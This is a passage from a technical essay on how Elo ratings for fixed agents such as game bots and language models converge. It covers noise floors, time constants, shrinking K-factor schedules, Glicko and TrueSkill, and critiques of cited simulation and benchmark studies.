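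For agents that never change, the order of the games carries no information about skill, so this variation is noise. For people, the order does carry information, because players improve or decline and who plays whom changes. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) compared ratings from real chess games in their original order with ratings from 100 shuffles of the same games. The original order was a clear outlier (p = 0.01, about the lowest value that 100 shuffles can give).

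### Averaging the noise away

A smaller K makes ratings fluctuate less once they settle, but they take longer to get there. Reducing K over time is meant to give both fast early progress and low noise later. Another option is to keep K constant and average the ratings over time.

The simpler method is to let the ratings run until the starting values no longer matter, then report the mean of an agent's later ratings instead of the last one. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove that these averages come close to the true ratings with high probability. Part of the remaining error comes from the bias, which depends on K, and the rest shrinks with the number of games. If K is suitably small for the length of the tournament, then for many schedules the accuracy matches the best known guarantees for batch fits, up to logarithmic factors.

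The size of the improvement follows from the noise floor. Neighbouring readings are nearly copies of each other, since an error takes about $4s/K$ of the agent's games to fade. An average over $n$ games is therefore worth only about $nK/(8s)$ independent readings. Dividing the variance of one reading by this number gives

$$\frac{sK/2}{nK/(8s)} = \frac{4s^2}{n}$$

If a player's rating is averaged over $n$ games between near-equals, the average has a standard deviation of $2s/\sqrt{n}$, or about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, whatever the value of K. This is 11 points after 1,000 games and 3.5 after 10,000. A batch fit to the same games would be about as precise. For the top Ludo bots, whose many easy wins carry little information, averaging over the whole run would have left about 2 points of noise in each rating, compared with 37 in the final rating.

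The other method is to average the ratings over shuffled orders of the games, which requires a record of every game. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) tested this on language models. It took 1,000 results between two models, reshuffled them many times, reset both ratings to 1400 before each replay and averaged the ratings across replays. At K = 32, averaging over 1,000 shuffles reduces the standard deviation due to order from 53 points to about 1.7. This can still be too much for models that are almost level. In *Ranking Unraveled* (2024), which used K = 3 and K = 5 and up to 1,000 shuffles, the ratings became steadier but the ranks of two models could still change.

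Shuffling can't remove the noise from having played few games, because every shuffle contains the same wins and losses. Suppose two equally strong agents play 100 games and one of them wins 58 by luck. Every replay includes those 58 wins, so the average rating gap settles at nearly 60 points, and more shuffles only estimate that wrong number more precisely. A new set of 100 games might favour the other agent. *An Augmented Rating System for Test cricket* (2026) replayed the matches of two championship cycles in 1,000 orders and claims "order-robustness and not anything stronger".

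The chess test in *OpaqueToolsBench* shows that ratings can remain noisy. At each turn, a language model chooses which of several undocumented chess engines to take a move from. Its opponents are versions of the Stockfish engine rated about 800, 1600 and 2400. A run of games against the strongest opponent can push the online rating down, so the benchmark averages over shuffles of its 300 games. *OpaqueToolsBench* calls this bootstrapping and says that it eliminates the variance, but every shuffle contains the same games. A true bootstrap draws games with replacement, so some repeat and others are left out, and the spread of the resulting ratings estimates how much the rating would change with new games.

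In one setting, GPT-5 was rated 1020 with the benchmark's own method for improving the engines' descriptions and 966 with a rival method. If each version played 100 games against each opponent, with no draws, nearly all the information about its rating comes from the games against the weakest opponent, because a player rated around 1000 loses almost all the others. Under the Elo model, each rating then has a standard error of a little under 40 points. The difference between the ratings is 54 points, with a standard error of about 53.

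## How many games does an agent need to reach its level?

A new agent starts with an arbitrary rating that its early games correct. How many games this takes depends on K and on how evenly matched the agent and its opponents are.

Between equals, a rating that is slightly too high, by $e$ points, falls by an average of $Ke/(4s)$ per game, as the calculation of the noise floor showed. If the agent's real expected score against correctly rated opponents is $p$, then $p(1-p)$ takes the place of 1/4, and the average fall is $K\,p(1-p)\,e/s$. Every game removes the same fraction of the remaining error, and after $n$ games the average error is

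$$e_n \approx e_0\, e^{-n/\tau}, \qquad \tau = \frac{s}{K\,p(1-p)}$$

The time constant $\tau$ is the number of games the agent must play for the average error to shrink to 37% of its starting size. Against equally strong opponents, $\tau = 4s/K$. If the opponents differ in strength, the formula for $\tau$ uses the average of $p(1-p)$ over the agent's games.

After two time constants, 14% of the initial error remains, and after three, 5%. Zanco and colleagues suggest waiting for three because the curve looks flat by then, while Szczecinski accepts two to three. The table applies the formula to four common values of K.

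| K | Time constant, even matches | Two to three time constants | Time constant if the agent scores 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43 games | 87–130 games | 131 games |
| 20 | 35 | 69–104 | 105 |
| 32 | 22 | 43–65 | 66 |
| 60 | 12 | 23–35 | 35 |

For K = 60, Szczecinski reports a range of 35 to 50 games. This appears to be an error, since his formula gives 23 to 35.

FIDE's rule of thumb is that a rating "turns over" in about 75 games at K = 10 and 30 games at K = 25, which is close to one time constant (69 and 28 games). Another popular rule, which Zanco and colleagues trace through the sports literature, is that ratings converge after about 30 matches. They call it misleading because results are random and no fixed number of games can guarantee convergence. The rule also doesn't depend on K, although on the usual scale 30 even matches amount to two or three time constants only if K is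 between about 46 and 69.

The exponential formula describes small errors. When a rating is far off, the limit of K points per game slows its return, and Cortez and Tossounian note that the number of games needed is then proportional to the distance. With K = 16, an agent rated 1,000 points above equally skilled opponents loses just under 8 points per game at first, and one rated 2,000 points above them loses hardly any more per game.

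### A strong newcomer, game by game

For example, an agent with a true rating of 1400 might start at 1000 and play opponents whose ratings stay fixed at 1000, with K set to 16. It scores an average of 0.909 per game against them. The formula predicts 0.5 for the first game, so the agent gains an average of 16 × (0.909 − 0.5) = 6.5 points. As its rating rises, the predicted score approaches 0.909 and the average gain shrinks toward zero.

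| Games played | Average rating | Predicted score | Average gain in the next game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | 0.500 | 6.5 |
| 19 | 1100 | 0.640 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 1200 | 0.760 | 2.4 |
| 115 | 1300 | 0.849 | 1.0 |
| 191 | 1350 | 0.882 | 0.4 |
| 275 | 1375 | 0.896 | 0.2 |
| 390 | 1390 | 0.904 | 0.1 |

The agent needs about 190 games to come within 50 points of its level. It covers the first 100 points in 19 games, but takes 115 games to get from 1375 to 1390. Treating the climb as a smooth curve gives a formula for the whole path. With $q = 1 - p$ and $r$ for the points gained so far divided by $s$, the number of games is

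$$n = \frac{s}{K}\left[\frac{r}{p} + \frac{1}{pq}\ln\frac{p-q}{p-q\,e^{r}}\right]$$

For a gain of 350 points this gives 192 games, one more than the step-by-step calculation.

Near its true level, the agent wins ten games out of eleven. The Elo formula already predicts most of these results, so the rating adjusts slowly, with a time constant of 131 games rather than the 43 for even matches. At this K, luck also moves the rating by about 37 points either way, so after roughly 230 games this noise is larger than what is left of the starting error.

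The same agent would approach its level faster if a ladder always paired it with correctly rated opponents at its current rating. Its predicted score would then always be 0.5. The first game would again bring 6.5 points on average, but at 1350 the agent would still gain 1.1 points per game instead of 0.4. It would come within 50 points of its level after about 100 games. With K doubled to 32, it would need about as many games (95) against the original opponents, but its rating would be noisier.

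### The Ludo bots and the 5,000-game figure

We can use the same arithmetic to work out how quickly the bots in *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* should have reached their levels. K was 16 for nearly the whole simulation, and we can estimate $p$ for every pairing from the final ratings.

For a top bot, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 against each of the other two top bots, between 0.08 and 0.09 against the middle bots, 0.03 against Random and almost zero against Defeat Seeking. The average is 0.116, so if one top bot's rating is wrong and all the other ratings have settled, its rating has a time constant of 93 games.

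However, the bots probably all started with the same rating, and the three strongest had to rise together. Games among the three can't raise their average rating, because one bot's gain is another's loss. Only their games against the other bots can raise it, and those are mostly lopsided. Based on all the pairings except Defeat Seeking's, the gap between the top three and the rest has a time constant of about 184 games per bot. Two to three time constants is 370 to 550 games.

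Defeat Seeking reaches its level far more slowly. Its final rating implies an average score of 0.0044, or about one win in 230 games. At that level, each loss lowers its rating by only 0.07 points, while a win raises it by almost 16. Its time constant is about 2,500 of its own games. If the other bots had their final ratings from the start and K was always 16, Defeat Seeking would fall to 300 after about 820 games and to 200 after about 1,600. It would need about 3,600 games to come within 50 points of its final rating of 60.

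The table compares the two possible readings of the 5,000 games after which the rating curves began to stabilise.

| | If 5,000 counts all games | If 5,000 counts a bot's own games |
|---|---|---|
| Games in the whole simulation | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| Own games per bot | 1,430 | 5,000 |
| Time constants passed, top three against the rest | 8 | 27 |
| Average rating of Defeat Seeking (final rating 60) | about 215 | about 90 |

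On either count, the gap between the strong and middle bots had stopped growing long before. The only slow change left was the fall in Defeat Seeking's rating, which slightly affected the other bots' ratings. The total number of points is fixed once every bot has the same K, so while Defeat Seeking's rating is 155 points too high, the other six are on average 26 points too low.

Counting each bot's own games therefore fits better with the claim that all seven bots had stabilised, but curves judged by eye are weak evidence. On a chart covering tens of thousands of games, a 300-game climb is a nearly vertical line at the left edge, so readers can't tell its length from the axis.

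The card-game simulation in *Adapting Skill Ratings to Luck-Based Hidden-Information Games* also gave a settling time of about 5,000 games. Each strategy played 45,000 games in random order, half of them as first player. The match is more likely to come from reading a round number off two long charts than from two different games having the same settling time. For agents of roughly similar strength at K = 16, 5,000 games per agent is more than a hundred time constants.

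### Agents that never win

Defeat Seeking must have won or drawn some games, because its final rating corresponds to about 230 wins or 460 draws in 52,600 games. If it had lost every game, its rating would be below −400 and still falling.

An agent that never wins or draws has no true rating to settle at. Its real expected score is zero, and the Elo formula predicts a small positive score at every finite rating, so each loss takes away a little more. Suppose it starts level with fixed opponents. Once it is $d$ points below them, it loses $K/(1+e^{d/s})$ points per game. Adding up those losses over $n$ games gives

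$$d + s\left(e^{d/s} - 1\right) = Kn$$

and for large $n$ the distance is close to $s\ln(Kn/s)$. The rating sinks logarithmically, by about 400 points for every tenfold increase in games. At K = 16, an agent that starts at 1000 is at about 636 after 100 losses, 221 after 1,000, −185 after 10,000 and −586 after 100,000. An agent that never loses rises in the same way.

The curve can easily look level while the rating is still falling. Between its 10,000th and 11,000th loss, the agent drops only about 17 points, which would look almost horizontal on a chart. The rating at which it seems to settle depends entirely on when the tournament ends.

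Machine-learning theory has a general version of this result. Data are linearly separable if some setting of a model's weights classifies every example correctly. The results of an agent that always loses are separable, because a low enough rating predicts every loss. *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) proves that the weights then grow without limit at any fixed step size, but the prediction error still goes to zero if the step is small enough. The agent's Elo rating therefore predicts its results better and better but never converges. Cortez and Tossounian's theorem about a stable equilibrium doesn't apply, because they assume that every player has some chance of beating every other.

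*CoArena* (2026) describes a live arena for agents that operate computers. The arena withholds a new agent's fitted rating until the agent has played 30 rated battles, and until then it shows the online value with an interval as wide as the whole scale. If an agent has no wins or no losses, its fitted rating depends on the penalty that keeps ratings finite and is weak evidence of the agent's skill.

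Thirty battles don't guarantee a win, though. An agent that wins 5% of its games loses its first 30 about one time in five.

### Simulated leagues and real ones

In a simulation, the true ratings are known, so the error can be measured directly. Szczecinski simulated 30 players whose true ratings had a standard deviation of about 123 points. They met at random, with a home advantage worth about 61 points. His average curves follow the exponential formula well, both at K = 60 and at an average K of 20.

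The even-match formula is slightly optimistic for such a league, because some of the games are lopsided. Zanco and colleagues estimate the average of $p(1-p)$ when true ratings follow a bell curve. If the variance is $v$, measured in units of $s^2$, and there is no home advantage, the average is roughly

$$h \approx \frac{1}{4\sqrt{1+v}}$$

and $s/(Kh)$ replaces $4s/K$ as the time constant. With the home advantage and the size of the league included, their theory gives 42 games instead of 35 for Szczecinski's league at an average K of 20.

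*Assessing the Convergence of the Elo Ranking Model*, by Robbins, reports a larger set of simulations. The players had fixed skills with a standard deviation of 200 points, and all of them started with a rating of 1500. Each played one game per round against a random opponent for 250 rounds, and Robbins repeated this 500 times for each of several values of K between 10 and 40. At K = 10 the average error was still falling when the simulation ended, because 250 rounds is fewer than two and a half time constants. With skills this far apart, the formula above gives a time constant of 106 games at K = 10 and 26 games at K = 40. The ratings at K = 40 settled quickly but with a larger final error.

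The ratings put players in roughly the right order long before they reached the players' true levels. In a league of 30 players with an 82-game season, the correlation between ratings and true skills passed 0.9 between games 20 and 30. By then, at K = 20, an average rating has covered only about 40% of the distance to its true value. The gaps between ratings are still too small, but the order can be largely right because all ratings start from the same number and move towards their true values at a similar rate.

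After 250 rounds in the large population, the correlation was above 0.98 at K = 10 and just under 0.95 at K = 40. These figures describe the whole field, where many players are hundreds of points apart, so players of similar strength may still be ranked in the wrong order.

Predicted chances of winning were less accurate. Robbins found that with K at 20 or more, the average error stayed above 10 percentage points. This seems to be the error in the difference between the two players' chances, which would mean an error of at least five points in each player's own chance.

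A 17-game season was too short on any measure. The correlation never reached 0.9, and at K = 20 the average rating was still more than 100 points off at the end. Robbins then gave the players starting ratings equal to their true skill plus a random error. When the error had a standard deviation of 50 points, the order was good from the first game. When it was 300 points, the order at the end of the season was worse than if all players had started with the same rating. Estimating a new agent's starting rating therefore saves games only if the estimate is reasonably accurate.

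The time constant also explains the volleyball results of Zanco and colleagues. Teams in the Italian league differ greatly in strength and play 22 to 28 games in a regular season. At K = 17, the time constant is about 70 of a team's own games, so roughly two-thirds or more of the starting error remained at the end of the season. At K = 151, it is about 8 games, so a season lasts around three time constants. Their theory gives K = 151 as the best constant K for a quarter of a season. It would be a poor choice for a tournament of thousands of games, because the noise would far outweigh the time saved.

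Ratings adjust slowly in international football because K is small and teams play few games. FIFA has used an Elo-style system for men's national teams since 2018. Its scale constant is about 261, and a friendly has a K of only 5 or 10. If a team played only even friendlies at K = 10, its rating would have a time constant of 104 matches.

Szczecinski examined 5,719 matches played between June 2018 and July 2024, and calculated each team's time constant from its average K. In 2020, no team had completed one time constant. By 2024, 80% of teams were still below one and 98% were below two. For most teams, more than a third of any error in the 2018 starting rating therefore remained. Weak teams were slowest because they rarely qualify for the important matches where K is large.

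Szczecinski also describes a way to spot this without knowing the true ratings. While ratings are still spreading out from a common start, the gaps between them are too small, so favourites win more often than the formula predicts. Once they have settled, noise makes the gaps slightly too large on average and favourites do a little worse than predicted. One can therefore fit the scale constant to the results and compare it with the nominal one. In the simulated league, the ratio after convergence was 1.13 at K = 20 and 1.45 at K = 60. In the FIFA data it was 0.54, where settled and noise-free ratings would have given 0.78. (That figure is below 1 because of how his model handles draws.)

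The Ludo bots pass this test. Szczecinski's formula predicts a ratio of about 1.02 for their ratings at K = 16, and the regression slope of 0.0056 corresponds to 1.03. This is consistent with the conclusion that the starting ratings no longer mattered for most of the simulation.

### Who plays whom

All these estimates assume that any agent can play any other. If most games are played within separate groups, the ratings inside each group can settle quickly while the gap between the groups remains wrong, because a game between two members of the same group gives no information about an error that both ratings share.

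In the bounds of Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, the number $\lambda$ captures this effect. It is called the spectral gap. Let $q_{ij}$ be the chance that the next game is between players $i$ and $j$. Give each player an error $x_i$ such that the errors add up to zero. Then

$$\lambda = \min_{x}\ \frac{\sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

A game can show only the difference between two players' errors, so the numerator measures how much of the error shows up in games. The minimum is reached by the pattern of errors that shows up least under the schedule. For players of similar strength, that pattern has a time constant of $4s/(K\lambda)$ games, counted across the whole pool.

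Their main theorem concerns ratings averaged over $t$ games, after a warm-up period. If $A_i$ is player $i$'s average and $\rho_i$ its true rating, both in units of $s$, then with high probability

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i-\rho_i)^2 \;\le\; \frac{C\,e^{4M}}{\lambda n}\left(\frac{K}{s} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda t}\right)$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $n$ and $M$ are again the number of players and the cap on ratings. The first term in the brackets comes from the bias, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the second shrinks. The warm-up must last at least on the order of $e^{2M}(s/K)(\log n)/\lambda$ games, so large differences in strength and a small spectral gap both lengthen it.

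If all pairings are equally likely, $\lambda = 2/(n-1)$, and $\lambda t$ is almost exactly the number of games each player has played. The number of games each agent needs therefore hardly depends on pool size, apart from logarithmic factors. A pool of 700 agents needs about a hundred times as many games in total as a pool of seven, but each agent plays about the same number in both.

The number of games needed changes when the groups rarely play each other. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti simulated 40 players in two groups of 20, with an average gap of 174 points between the groups and K at about 17. Any two players in the same group could play each other, but only certain pairs from different groups could. The table applies the time-constant formula to their set-up, treating the games as even and all permitted pairings as equally likely.

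| Pairs that can meet across the groups | Share of games between groups | Time constant of the slowest error, own games |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 51% | 39 |
| 20, one for each player | 5% | 400 |
| 1 | 0.3% | about 8,300 |

The simulations covered 20,000 games, an average of 1,000 per player. That is plenty in the first case but a fraction of one time constant in the last. As the theory predicts, the ratings converged far more slowly when all pairings were equally likely than when the schedule was designed to maximise $\lambda$.

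The optimal schedule has many more games between the two groups. When only one pair of players connects two large groups, this cuts the total number of games needed from the order of $n^3$ to the order of $n$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. However, those two players have to play an enormous number of games, which would be impractical for people but is feasible for programs if each game takes little compute.

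Playing several games at once doesn't always help agents reach their level sooner. When only one pair of players connects the two groups, each round can include only one game between the groups. In the simulations with one such pair, the parallel schedule needed about as many rounds as the sequential one needed games, and more than ten times as many games in total. When each player had a partner in the other group, each round could include 20 games between the groups, and the number of rounds fell sharply.

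Lopsided games can isolate an agent in much the same way. Defeat Seeking played every other bot as often as any bot did, so the schedule was as well connected as possible. But it lost nearly all of those games, and an expected loss hardly changes a rating. Its rating would have fallen considerably faster with a few opponents rated between Random's 775 and its own 60.

Ladders that match players by rating avoid most lopsided games, which is why the strong newcomer needed only about 100 games there. But if the ratings of two groups of agents drift so far apart that the ladder stops pairing them, the pool splits, $\lambda$ falls to zero, and no number of further games can correct the rating gap between the groups.

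New agents can also catch up faster if the schedule favours them. *CoArena* selects agents with a weight of $1/\sqrt{m+4}$, where $m$ is the number of battles an agent has already played, so a newcomer has five times the weight of an agent with 96 battles. The newcomer plays its games sooner, though it still needs the same number of them.

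## Does a K-factor that shrinks with experience make ratings settle sooner?

A K-factor that starts large and then shrinks brings a new agent's rating to its level sooner, but the schedule in the Ludo experiment saved each bot fewer than 20 games. A schedule's effect depends mostly on how long K stays large and on its final value.

With a constant K, ratings that settle faster are also noisier. In even matches, the time constant is $4s/K$ and the long-run variance is $sK/2$. Their product is $2s^2$ whatever K is, so halving the settling time doubles the variance. Shrinking K with experience is an attempt to avoid this trade-off.

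### Schedules in use

| System | How K falls |
|---|---|
| FIDE | 40 for a player's first 30 games, then 20, then 10 for good once the player reaches 2400 |
| Ludo bots | 60 for five games, 30 for the next five, then 16 |
| US Chess | 800 divided by a capped count of games, down to about 13 |
| Squava programs | 800 divided by the number of games, with no lower limit |
| Free Internet Chess Server | set by the uncertainty of the rating, starting at about 350 and never below 16 |

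FIDE also gives K = 40 to players under 18 while they are rated below 2300, since young players improve quickly.

US Chess used to set K at 32, 24 or 16 by rating alone. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) gives the current formula as $K = 800/(N' + m)$, where $m$ is the number of games in the event and $N'$ is the "effective" number of games the player had played before it. In a four-game event, a player with six effective games has K = 80, and one with 50 has K = 14.8. The effective count never exceeds 50, and the limit is lower for weaker players. For someone rated 1700 it is 20, so their K in a four-game event never falls below 33. Players with eight games or fewer have no K. US Chess instead looks for the rating at which their expected scores add up to their actual score, which amounts to a small batch fit.

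*Algorithmic Squava player Elo ratings*, written by a hobbyist, uses this formula without the limit to rate four programs that play the board game squava. Each program started at 1300 with 14 effective games, so its K was 53 in the first game and kept falling as it played more games.

### The best schedule for even matches

For a fixed agent in even matches, there is an exact answer to how fast K should fall. The noise-floor calculation gave the error after one game. With a K that depends on the game number $n$, it reads

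$$e_n = \left(1 - \frac{K_n}{4s}\right)e_{n-1} + K_n\varepsilon_n, \qquad \varepsilon_n = \pm\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Set $K_n = 4s/n$, which is about $695/n$ on the usual scale, and multiply both sides by $n$:

$$n\,e_n = (n-1)\,e_{n-1} + 4s\,\varepsilon_n$$

Each game now adds its luck to a running total, and all games count equally. The starting error drops out after the first game, because the factor in front of it is zero. What remains is

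$$e_n = \frac{4s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{4s}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{n}}{2} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The error is 35 points after 100 games and 11 after 1,000. A batch fit has the same error, because each evenly matched game provides $1/(4s^2)$ of statistical information about a rating, so the variance after $n$ games is $4s^2/n$. After about 87 games, this schedule is as accurate as a constant K of 16 ever gets.

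The derivation replaces the logistic curve with a straight line, which is a poor approximation for the first few games. K is 695 in the first game, so a win over an equally rated opponent adds 347 points. In practice, one would limit the early rating changes.

No schedule can do much better than $347/\sqrt{n}$ from wins and losses alone. Doing better requires more information per game, which in chess can come from the moves. In *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess*, Zhou, Fu and Yang (2026) use an engine to measure how much each move worsens the player's position. They compare these measurements with what is normal for a player of that rating, and correct the Elo rating once they have enough evidence. In their experiments on online chess games, the corrected ratings tracked changes in skill faster than Elo did. The method needs an engine that can judge every move reliably, which many games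 don't have.

### What a starting rating is worth

The $4s/n$ schedule throws away the starting rating, which is wasteful if that rating is roughly right. Suppose starting errors have a variance of $V_0$. Choosing each K to make the next variance as small as possible gives

$$K_n = \frac{4s}{n + n_0}, \qquad n_0 = \frac{4s^2}{V_0}$$

The constant $n_0$ is the number of even games that would give as much information about a player's skill as the starting rating does. It is about 1 if starting ratings are typically off by 350 points, and 48 if they are typically off by 50. A first K of 60 is right when they are typically off by about 107 points. The Ludo bots' final ratings were typically about 446 points away from the starting rating of 1000, so by this formula their first K should have been much larger than 60.

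If an event has $m$ even games, all rated at once, the same calculation gives $K = 4s/(n_0 + m)$, where $4s \approx 695$. US Chess uses $K = 800/(N' + m)$, where $N'$ is the effective number of games and replaces $n_0$. The larger constant gives recent results about 15% more weight.

Chan (2022), in *MSE-optimal K-factor of the Elo rating system for round-robin tournament*, looks for the K that minimises the mean squared error of the new ratings when everyone plays everyone. The exact answer depends on the players' true ratings, which are unknown, so Chan averages over a model of them. The best K depends strongly on the number of players and on how widely true ratings vary around the pre-tournament ratings. The simpler formula above shows the same dependence. With ten players, who play nine games each, it gives K = 12 if the old ratings are typically off by 50 points and K = 58 if they are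 off by 200.

Chan also proves that, when the round-robin is repeated many times and rated with the best K, the new ratings approach the true ones, up to a linear approximation. In the simpler formula, K times the number of games then approaches $4s$, or 695. FIDE caps this product at 700 for each rating period. FIDE doesn't explain the limit in its regulations, but it is almost exactly the point beyond which a batch of even games would overshoot the level the results indicate.

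### Why counting games fails in lopsided matches

A schedule based on the number of games assumes that every game is equally informative. If an agent's real expected score is $p$, each game with $K_n = c/n$ removes a fraction $c\,p(1-p)/(sn)$ of its remaining error. Multiplying those reductions together gives

$$e_n \propto n^{-c\,p(1-p)/s}$$

With $c = 4s$, the exponent is $-4p(1-p)$. It is −1 in even matches but only −0.33 for an agent that scores 0.909. At that rate, reducing the error to a tenth would take about a thousand times as many games. The rating stalls because K shrinks before the games have provided enough information to correct the rating.

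When an agent scores above about 0.85, the exponent is closer to zero than −0.5, so the starting error fades more slowly than the luck in a batch fit. For the top Ludo bots, $p(1-p)$ averaged 0.116, which gives an exponent of −0.46, so a schedule of $695/n$ would have been a poor choice for them. The best constant for a given $p$ is $s/(p(1-p))$, about 2,100 for an agent that scores 0.909, but using it requires knowing $p$.

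Glicko, a rating system that the statistician Mark Glickman invented in the mid-1990s, avoids this problem. It stores a second number for each player, the rating deviation or RD, which estimates the standard deviation of the rating's error. The Free Internet Chess Server explains its version in FICS's *Vek-splanation of the Glicko Ratings System*. When the opponent's rating is certain, the update has

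$$K = \frac{1/s}{\dfrac{1}{RD^2} + \dfrac{E(1-E)}{s^2}}, \qquad \frac{1}{RD_{\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{RD^2} + \frac{E(1-E)}{s^2}$$

In even matches, Glicko's K follows exactly the schedule $4s/(n+n_0)$. The server starts new players with an RD of 350, so K is about $695/(n+1)$. In lopsided games, $E(1-E)$ is small, so the RD hardly falls and K stays larger. After 100 games in which an agent scores 0.909, Glicko's K is still about 20, while $695/(n+1)$ has fallen to 7.

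Glicko also accounts for the opponent's uncertainty. A newcomer's first win over an equally rated opponent adds 175 points if the opponent's rating is certain and 162 if the opponent is also new. The opponent's rating change depends on the opponent's RD, so an established player loses far less than the newcomer gains.

TrueSkill works on the same principle. It describes each player's skill by a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation, sigma, which generally shrinks as results come in. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel designed it at Microsoft for online games, including team games and games with more than two sides. They report in *TrueSkill(TM)* that it was more accurate and converged faster than Elo. Battlesnake, a competition between programmed snakes, uses TrueSkill for its leaderboard, and TextArena uses a modified version for text games.

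These systems were made for people, whose skill changes. *TrueSkill Allowing the skills to vary* explains that TrueSkill can widen each player's curve before a new game, which makes the rating respond more to the result. Suppose a system on the Elo scale adds $\tau^2$ to the variance $V$ before every game. An even game removes about $V^2/(4s^2)$, so the variance stops changing when $V = 2s\tau$. Since K is about $V/s$, K settles at $2\tau$.

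A constant K of 16 is therefore about right for a player whose strength drifts randomly by 8 points per game. For a program that never changes, the drift $\tau$ is zero, and K should keep falling.

### Two conditions, and a floor of 16

The theory of stochastic approximation, which dates from the 1950s, gives two conditions for a noisy step-by-step procedure to settle on the right answer:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} K_n = \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} K_n^2 < \infty$$

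If the first sum were finite, the rating could move only a limited distance and might stop before reaching the agent's true rating. If the second were infinite, random results would keep moving the rating forever. The two conditions guarantee convergence under some mild assumptions, including that the true rating is finite. They don't guarantee speed, so any schedule of the form $c/n$ can meet both, including those that stall in lopsided matches.

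A constant K fails the second condition, and so does a schedule that ends at 16. The Ludo bots' long-run noise was therefore about 37 points, the level for K = 16, whatever K had been in their first ten games. The Free Internet Chess Server also has a minimum K of 16. Against equal opponents with settled ratings, Glicko's K would fall below 16 after about 42 games, and from then on the server uses 16 instead. The RD formula doesn't account for this minimum, so for a frozen program that played without long breaks, the RD would fall to about 11 after 1,000 even games, although the rating would still vary by about 37 points.

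Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti's averaging method avoids both problems. It is about as accurate as the best schedule in even matches, and because K stays constant, an agent's rating doesn't stall when many of its games are lopsided.

### What the Ludo schedule saves

The agent from the earlier example has a true rating of 1400, starts at 1000 and plays opponents fixed at 1000. The table shows how many games its average rating needs to reach each level under four schedules. The last is the Squava schedule, in which the first game counts as the fifteenth.

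| Average rating | K = 16 | K = 60 | 60/30/16 | 800/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 19 games | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 1200 | 50 | 13 | 31 | 24 |
| 1300 | 115 | 30 | 96 | about 130 |
| 1350 | 191 | 50 | 173 | about 640 |
| 1375 | 275 | 72 | 256 | about 3,500 |
| 1390 | 390 | 103 | 371 | about 36,000 |
| Long-run noise | 37 points | 72 points | 37 points | falls toward zero |

The Ludo schedule is 18 or 19 games ahead of a constant K of 16 from 1200 onward, and the lead never grows. Average progress depends almost entirely on the sum of the K values so far. Five games at 60 and five at 30 add up to 450, so those ten games produce about as much average progress as 28 games at 16.

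The same calculation applies to the Ludo bots, whoever their opponents were. The early phase saved each bot about 18 games, or about 63 games across the whole simulation of 184,000. The curves flattened after 5,000 games. Even if that figure is the total for all seven bots, 18 games are only about 1% of what each bot had played by then. Maitra and co-authors are right that a larger early K speeds up convergence, but the effect is too small to see on their chart.

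A longer early phase would save more games. With K at 60 for the first 50 games and 16 afterwards, the strong newcomer would reach 1350 about 140 games sooner than with K at 16 throughout. Its rating would be noisier when K dropped to 16, and the extra noise would take time to fade at the smaller K.

Large early steps also make ratings less accurate for agents that start near the right level. If an agent's starting rating is exactly right and it plays ten games against equals, its rating will typically end up 55 points off under 60/30/16, compared with 23 under constant 16. Naive and Limited Information probably started near the right level, since they finished within seven points of 1000.

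### Tests on games between people

The Ludo paper compares several schedules, but only on human games. Its data cover 4,640,765 games among 320,978 players over two and a half months of 2024. Maitra and co-authors computed ratings under each schedule, used the rating differences in a logistic regression to predict winners, and compared the F1 scores. They tried three pairs of cut-offs, one at 5 and 10 games and two that came from percentiles of the number of games players had played.

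| K | Cut-offs at 5 and 10 games | 10th and 25th percentiles | 25th and 50th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/16 | 0.554 | 0.553 | 0.554 |
| 30/16/8 | 0.554 | 0.549 | 0.551 |
| 100/50/25 | 0.548 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Constant 30 | 0.548 | 0.548 | 0.548 |

The best schedules beat a constant K of 30 by 0.006. With so many games, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it is very small in practice. These players averaged only 29 games each, so a good schedule for newcomers should have had plenty of room to help.

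The results also don't show which part of the schedule helped. The 60/30/16 schedule starts with a larger K than the constant 30 and ends with a smaller one. The 30/16/8 schedule starts at 30 and does equally well with the first pair of cut-offs, which suggests that the smaller K later may account for much of the gain. A run with constant 16 would have helped to separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

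F1 is a blunt measure here because it reflects only whether the regression predicted the right winner. Two schedules can lead to the same predicted winners and still differ in how accurately they estimate win probabilities.

The human ratings contain some information about skill. The regression predicted the winner in 52% of games between players within 30 points of each other, 66% when they were 100 to 200 points apart, and 75% when they were 200 to 500 points apart. But the fitted slope was 0.0046 per rating point instead of the theoretical 0.00576, so the rating gaps were about 25% too wide for the results. Szczecinski shows that noise widens the gaps between settled ratings in this way. For K = 16 and ratings as spread out as these, his formula gives about 20%.

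The schedule may also have raised the average rating. Players started at 1000, but the average rating in the paper's summary is 1096, and more than three-quarters of the ratings are above 1000. If the summary covers all the players, the unequal K values added an average of 96 points per player.

Tests on chess also found a small gain. Stephenson (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Performance Of Chess Ratings With The PlayerRatings Package*, used games from a collection of about 1.8 million to predict results in 2007. The error measure is scaled so that random guessing scores 100, and lower is better. A constant K of 27 scored 90.131. A K of 32 for a player's first 30 games and 26 afterwards scored 90.030, and Glicko scored 90.021. Both beat random guessing by a margin about 1% larger than the constant K's.

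Changing the overall level of K made more difference. FIDE's values at the time were 30 for new players and 15 or 10 for others. Raising the 15 and the 10 by 5 each improved predictions by 3.32%, so Stephenson recommended a larger K for experienced players. A larger K suits people because their skill changes, but for a frozen program with a long record, the best K is smaller than any of these values.

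### A flat curve can be wrong

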